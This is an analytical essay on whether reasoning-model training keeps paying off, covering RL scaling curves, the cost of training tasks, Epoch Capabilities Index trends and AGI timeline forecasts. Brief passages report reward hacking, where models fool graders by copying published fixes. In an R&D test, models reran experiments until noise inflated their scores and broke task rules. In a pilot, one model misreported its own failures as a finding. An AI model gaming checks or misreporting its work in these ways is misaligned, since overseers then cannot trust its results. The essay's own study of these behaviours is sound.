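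Denain estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used around 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which works out to fivefold over a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports the same range of 5 to 10 times a year for several kinds of benchmark, though partly from Epoch's own data.

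Some of the saving comes from cheaper chips and from small models trained to imitate larger ones. More reasoning training can also teach models to reason more briefly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training that rewards correct answers but penalises long thinking. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then used more again as its accuracy rose further.

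Denain admits that the fall in price may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents and benchmarks may overstate the ability of models that learned by imitation. His argument works well for customers who can wait a year or two, but Ord is concerned with the frontier. If the hardest new tasks needed ten times as much inference each year, a 5- to 10-fold fall in price would at best keep the cost of attempting them flat and at worst let it double.

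### Straight lines and ceilings

Denain took the ScaleRL comparison from the largest public study of how reinforcement learning scales. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems. Where Josh You had assumed a log-linear rise (a constant gain with each tenfold increase in compute), they fitted a curve that levels off:

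```
R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)
```

Here R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R0 is that share before training. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve they fitted to the first half of the run, with a ceiling of 64.5% and a B of 1.7, closely predicted the second half. With that B, the model makes 2% of its gain by a tenth of C_mid, half by C_mid and 98% by ten times C_mid. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes within a hundredfold range of compute, and further training of the same kind adds almost nothing.

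The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. OpenAI may well have changed both between o1 and o3, which could explain why its chart climbs over a 10,000-fold range, in apparent conflict with the formula. Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, though early progress was slower. A larger model overtook the small one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. In their conference slides, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

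The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so a developer may not know which of the two a training run is following. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two training runs and could barely tell them apart. When they extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that mixed in programming problems levelled off. Both shapes predicted mathematics scores better than programming or planning scores.

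Company reports mostly show log-linear gains. Meta reports them for Muse Spark, with accuracy also rising smoothly on tasks that weren't in the training set. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports the same pattern over thousands of training steps, for a model that had never trained on another model's reasoning. These results support You's assumption over the ranges the companies chose to publish, but they can't rule out a ceiling with more training.

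The levelling-off may come partly from measuring progress by accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games and rated them with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players and have no upper limit. Ten times as much compute added roughly 220 to 240 Elo points, enough for the stronger agent to beat the weaker one about four times in five. The average game score was much harder to extrapolate. The agents were small networks rather than language models, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law fits every environment.

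The gain from reasoning training also depends on the base model. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned more from the same compute, although the advantage grew more slowly above 32 billion. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models pre-trained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning. This counts against treating pre-training and reinforcement learning as independent, as Ord's exchange rate does. A company that scales up both may gain more from each tenfold increase in reasoning training than the early charts suggest.

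### Tasks as the other input

Even a bigger model with a better algorithm needs tasks to train on. Developers buy or build RL environments, which are simulated settings such as a code repository or an imitation of Excel. Each environment contains tasks, and each task has a prompt and a grader that scores the attempt. Denain and a guest author, Chris Barber, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that supply them.

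Barber and Denain report that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A convincing copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000 before anyone has written a task for it. They compare these prices with Mechanize's estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each task, enough for, say, 320 attempts at $7.50 each. With compute included, a $200 task costs $2,600 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so the expensive one is the better buy if the model learns at least 1.7 times as much from it. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in making expensive tasks look worthwhile, but this reasoning is sound. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that tasks generated in bulk tend to be less varied and to give weaker feedback.

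Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. A model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, because all its attempts get the same grade. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. Hard tasks use a lot of compute because many batches of attempts contain no success. At a 3% success rate, this happens in 61% of batches of 16 attempts and 14% of batches of 64. As the model improves, tasks become too easy. One interviewee suggested discarding them at a success rate of around 70%. Khatri and colleagues dropped problems once the model solved them in 90% of attempts, and this raised the ceiling on its performance.

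Reusing tasks helps up to a point. Tan and colleagues found that repeating a small set of good mathematics problems worked nearly as well as a larger set. But a model learns nothing more from a task it has mastered, however much compute a company has.

Interviewees worried most about graders that a model can fool. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution or copy the fix from the repository's later history. If the grader accepts this, training reinforces the cheating. Environment builders said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

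Money is probably not the main obstacle. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, while OpenAI's projected R&D compute bill for 2026 was about $19 billion. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and training on them at Mechanize's rate would take another $2.4 billion of compute. The interviewees said the hard part was keeping quality up as production grew. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was not. Another interviewee said it was difficult to make sure that contractors had verified their tasks and hadn't simply had a language model write them. Many of these people sell environments and benefit when labs see tasks as scarce. But besides buying chips, a lab that wants to use ten times as much compute well has to find more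 good tasks or get more out of each one.

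## Whether measured progress slowed, and what that implies for AGI forecasts

Epoch AI's main measure of capability shows no slowdown since You's article. The best models have improved at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, about twice as fast as they did before reasoning models. This is evidence against his tentative suggestion that progress might slow, but it is only weak evidence of whether reasoning compute kept growing at its old pace.

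### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them. The current version uses 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It borrows a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

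```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))
```

Epoch estimates a capability for every model, and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark, jointly from the scores alone. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

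Epoch fixes the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score is meaningful only in comparison with others, but according to Epoch, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

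These are some of the scores in Epoch AI's data from September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124–131 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141–144 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 129–136 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137–141 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145–149 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159–166 |

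DeepSeek made R1 from V3, so the 6.6-point gap between them measures fairly directly how much reasoning training added. Models without reasoning training took about a year to improve by that much.

The index shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, one of which is that developers can train models to score well on them. Google DeepMind funded the paper that introduced the method, and some of its safety researchers helped write it, though Epoch AI's *Overview* states that Epoch has full rights over the index.

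### Epoch's test of o3

A benchmark score also depends on how long the model is allowed to reason. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%.

OpenAI used much more inference compute than Epoch did. By the time Epoch ran its test, the problem set had grown from 180 to 290 problems, and the released o3 wasn't the same model as the one from December. OpenAI's launch chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch's result. The 25% score may have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to the performance customers would get, and part of it came from inference compute rather than training.

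OpenAI also had access to most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions because it funded the benchmark, which made an outside test more valuable. Epoch now estimates that 43% of the original problems outside the hardest tier had errors, so even a perfect model would have scored only about 57% on them. The ECI rescales the old scores to account for these errors.

### Three analyses of the trend

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before that. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Data* puts the later rate at 15.5 points a year, up from 8.2. The growth rate changed in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models can't have started the acceleration if that date is exact. But the date may well be off, because if the fitted line can bend but not jump, a sudden jump in September can make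 the best-fitting bend fall several months earlier. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the link with reasoning models more directly. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and judged it mainly by how well it predicted the next six months. The four metrics were the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML.

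Across the first three metrics, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual metrics, so the exact shape is uncertain. For WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Models on that benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code, with no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on tasks like that. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend easy to miss.

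The agreement between the first three metrics is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's time horizons and several of the benchmarks in the mathematics index are also inputs to the ECI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a shared measurement artefact could explain why both the ECI and time horizons sped up in 2024, since people design benchmarks around what current models can do. Epoch notes that its three accelerating metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

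In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI analysis using only models that set a record on release. The 13 reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the 10 others by 6. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was almost 5 points above that of the other models. However, Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, so the 14 points a year measure frontier progress from all causes, including better pre-training.

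### Why steady progress doesn't settle the compute question

Josh You's article came out a month after o3. The frontier advanced at 13.4 points a year from o1 to o3, and at the same rate over the fourteen months from o3 to Claude Fable 5. The first figure covers only four months and both scores are uncertain by a point or two, so a modest change in pace could go undetected, though a large slowdown would be visible.

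If all 14 points a year had come from reasoning compute growing tenfold every four months, each tenfold increase would have added about 4.7 points. If compute growth had then slowed to fourfold a year, as You expected, the same returns would have added only 2.8 points a year. Progress has been far faster than that, so either reasoning compute kept growing quickly or something else made up the difference.

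The ECI can't show whether growth in reasoning compute slowed, because better algorithms, better training tasks, larger base models and longer answers also raise the score. But under most plausible assumptions about the starting point, reasoning compute growing a thousandfold every year would have reached the limit on total training compute by now. It seems more likely that the growth slowed and other improvements kept progress going.

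### The newest scores

Epoch changed how it calculates the ECI on 4 November 2026. The new Bayesian method produces a probability distribution for each model's capability, so Epoch can now estimate, for example, a 72% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

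Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Epoch's September trend had projected about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend line. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. In late August, still no model had beaten Fable 5's June score, and the frontier was 2.5 points below the line.

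New scores can also shift. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for Astra, three points below its November figure. It also reports a record 170 for Astra on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the ECI formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for 99%. An AI model's other scores limit the effect of this choice, but it probably matters most for the strongest models, which get the most near-perfect scores.

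### One acceleration or two

The frontier trend mixes companies together. Looking at OpenAI and Anthropic separately suggests another reading, in which each company sped up once, at different times. The rates below come from the first and last scores of each period in Epoch's September data:

| Company | Period | Change in ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2 |
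| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 142.7 to 161.7 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 119.5 to 150.0 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 23 |

OpenAI's acceleration coincides with its first reasoning models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its own acceleration. If this reading is right, the arrival of reasoning training explains OpenAI's acceleration but not Anthropic's. Larger base models, much more reinforcement learning or AI help with research could each have contributed.

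Anthropic probably did speed up, but it's hard to tell by how much. It started far behind OpenAI and was partly catching up, which raises its early rate. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the scores also makes a break easier to find. The range for Fable 5 alone means the rate in the last row could be anywhere from 17 to 29 points a year.

### Which AGI forecasts the argument would lengthen

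You's article doesn't give a date for AGI. His argument lengthens the timelines in forecasts that extend the pace of early 2025 and assume reasoning training will keep producing gains at the same rate. It matters less for forecasts based on the long-run growth of total training compute, because he expects growth in reasoning training to slow to that rate.

The size of the effect can be seen in a simple extrapolation. METR originally put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, takes 6.8 doublings. If 5 ECI points are worth one doubling:

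```
14 points a year:  a doubling every 4.3 months  →  September 2027
 6 points a year:  a doubling every 10 months   →  December 2030
```

A return to the pace of the non-reasoning models would delay the arrival of AI with a month-long time horizon by more than three years. That milestone isn't AGI, and the relationship between time horizons and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may have changed since the index launched. So far, ECI scores don't show the slowdown that would justify the later date.

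Ord's estimates support longer timelines for a different reason. If extra reasoning training improves models as little as he calculates, then once that training is expensive, developers will have to rely on larger pre-training runs and longer answers, both of which cost more. This argument is weaker if better algorithms have increased the gains from reasoning training, as Denain argues, or if pre-training has started improving faster.

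Recent evidence suggests that progress in pre-training has sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly its base models predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The data cover one company and one kind of text, and it's unclear how much a given fall in loss adds to useful ability. But the data make it less safe to assume that reasoning training is still the main source of progress.

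The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts the same month. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Faster research could make up for a slowdown in reasoning compute by producing better algorithms for the same chips.

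Former Epoch researcher Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, more than a decade later. The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently, since an AI could replace the best AI researchers long before AI did every job. Current staff member Anson Ho has made a narrower forecast about his own work. As Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recall in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the AI failed every task when Ho tried to automate his work in February 2026, but he predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

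### How well AI does on work that is hard to check

The short forecasts depend heavily on whether AI can do research, much of which has no automatic grader. Epoch tested part of this with InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a model after pre-training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method humans had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude nor GPT had seen this method.

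On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task. Most of that 15% seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation gave them better scores, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results.

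GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released during the work, probably had the human method in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither fully matched the original, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

This is only one task, and AI can speed up research without inventing a new method on its own. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a separate test that supports the same conclusion. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions themselves. These results are hard to reconcile with AI fully replacing top researchers very soon, but easier to reconcile with the claim that it already makes them faster.

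Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong and colleagues graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Every task's output would still have needed revision. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

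The team had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models she tested, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for employees.
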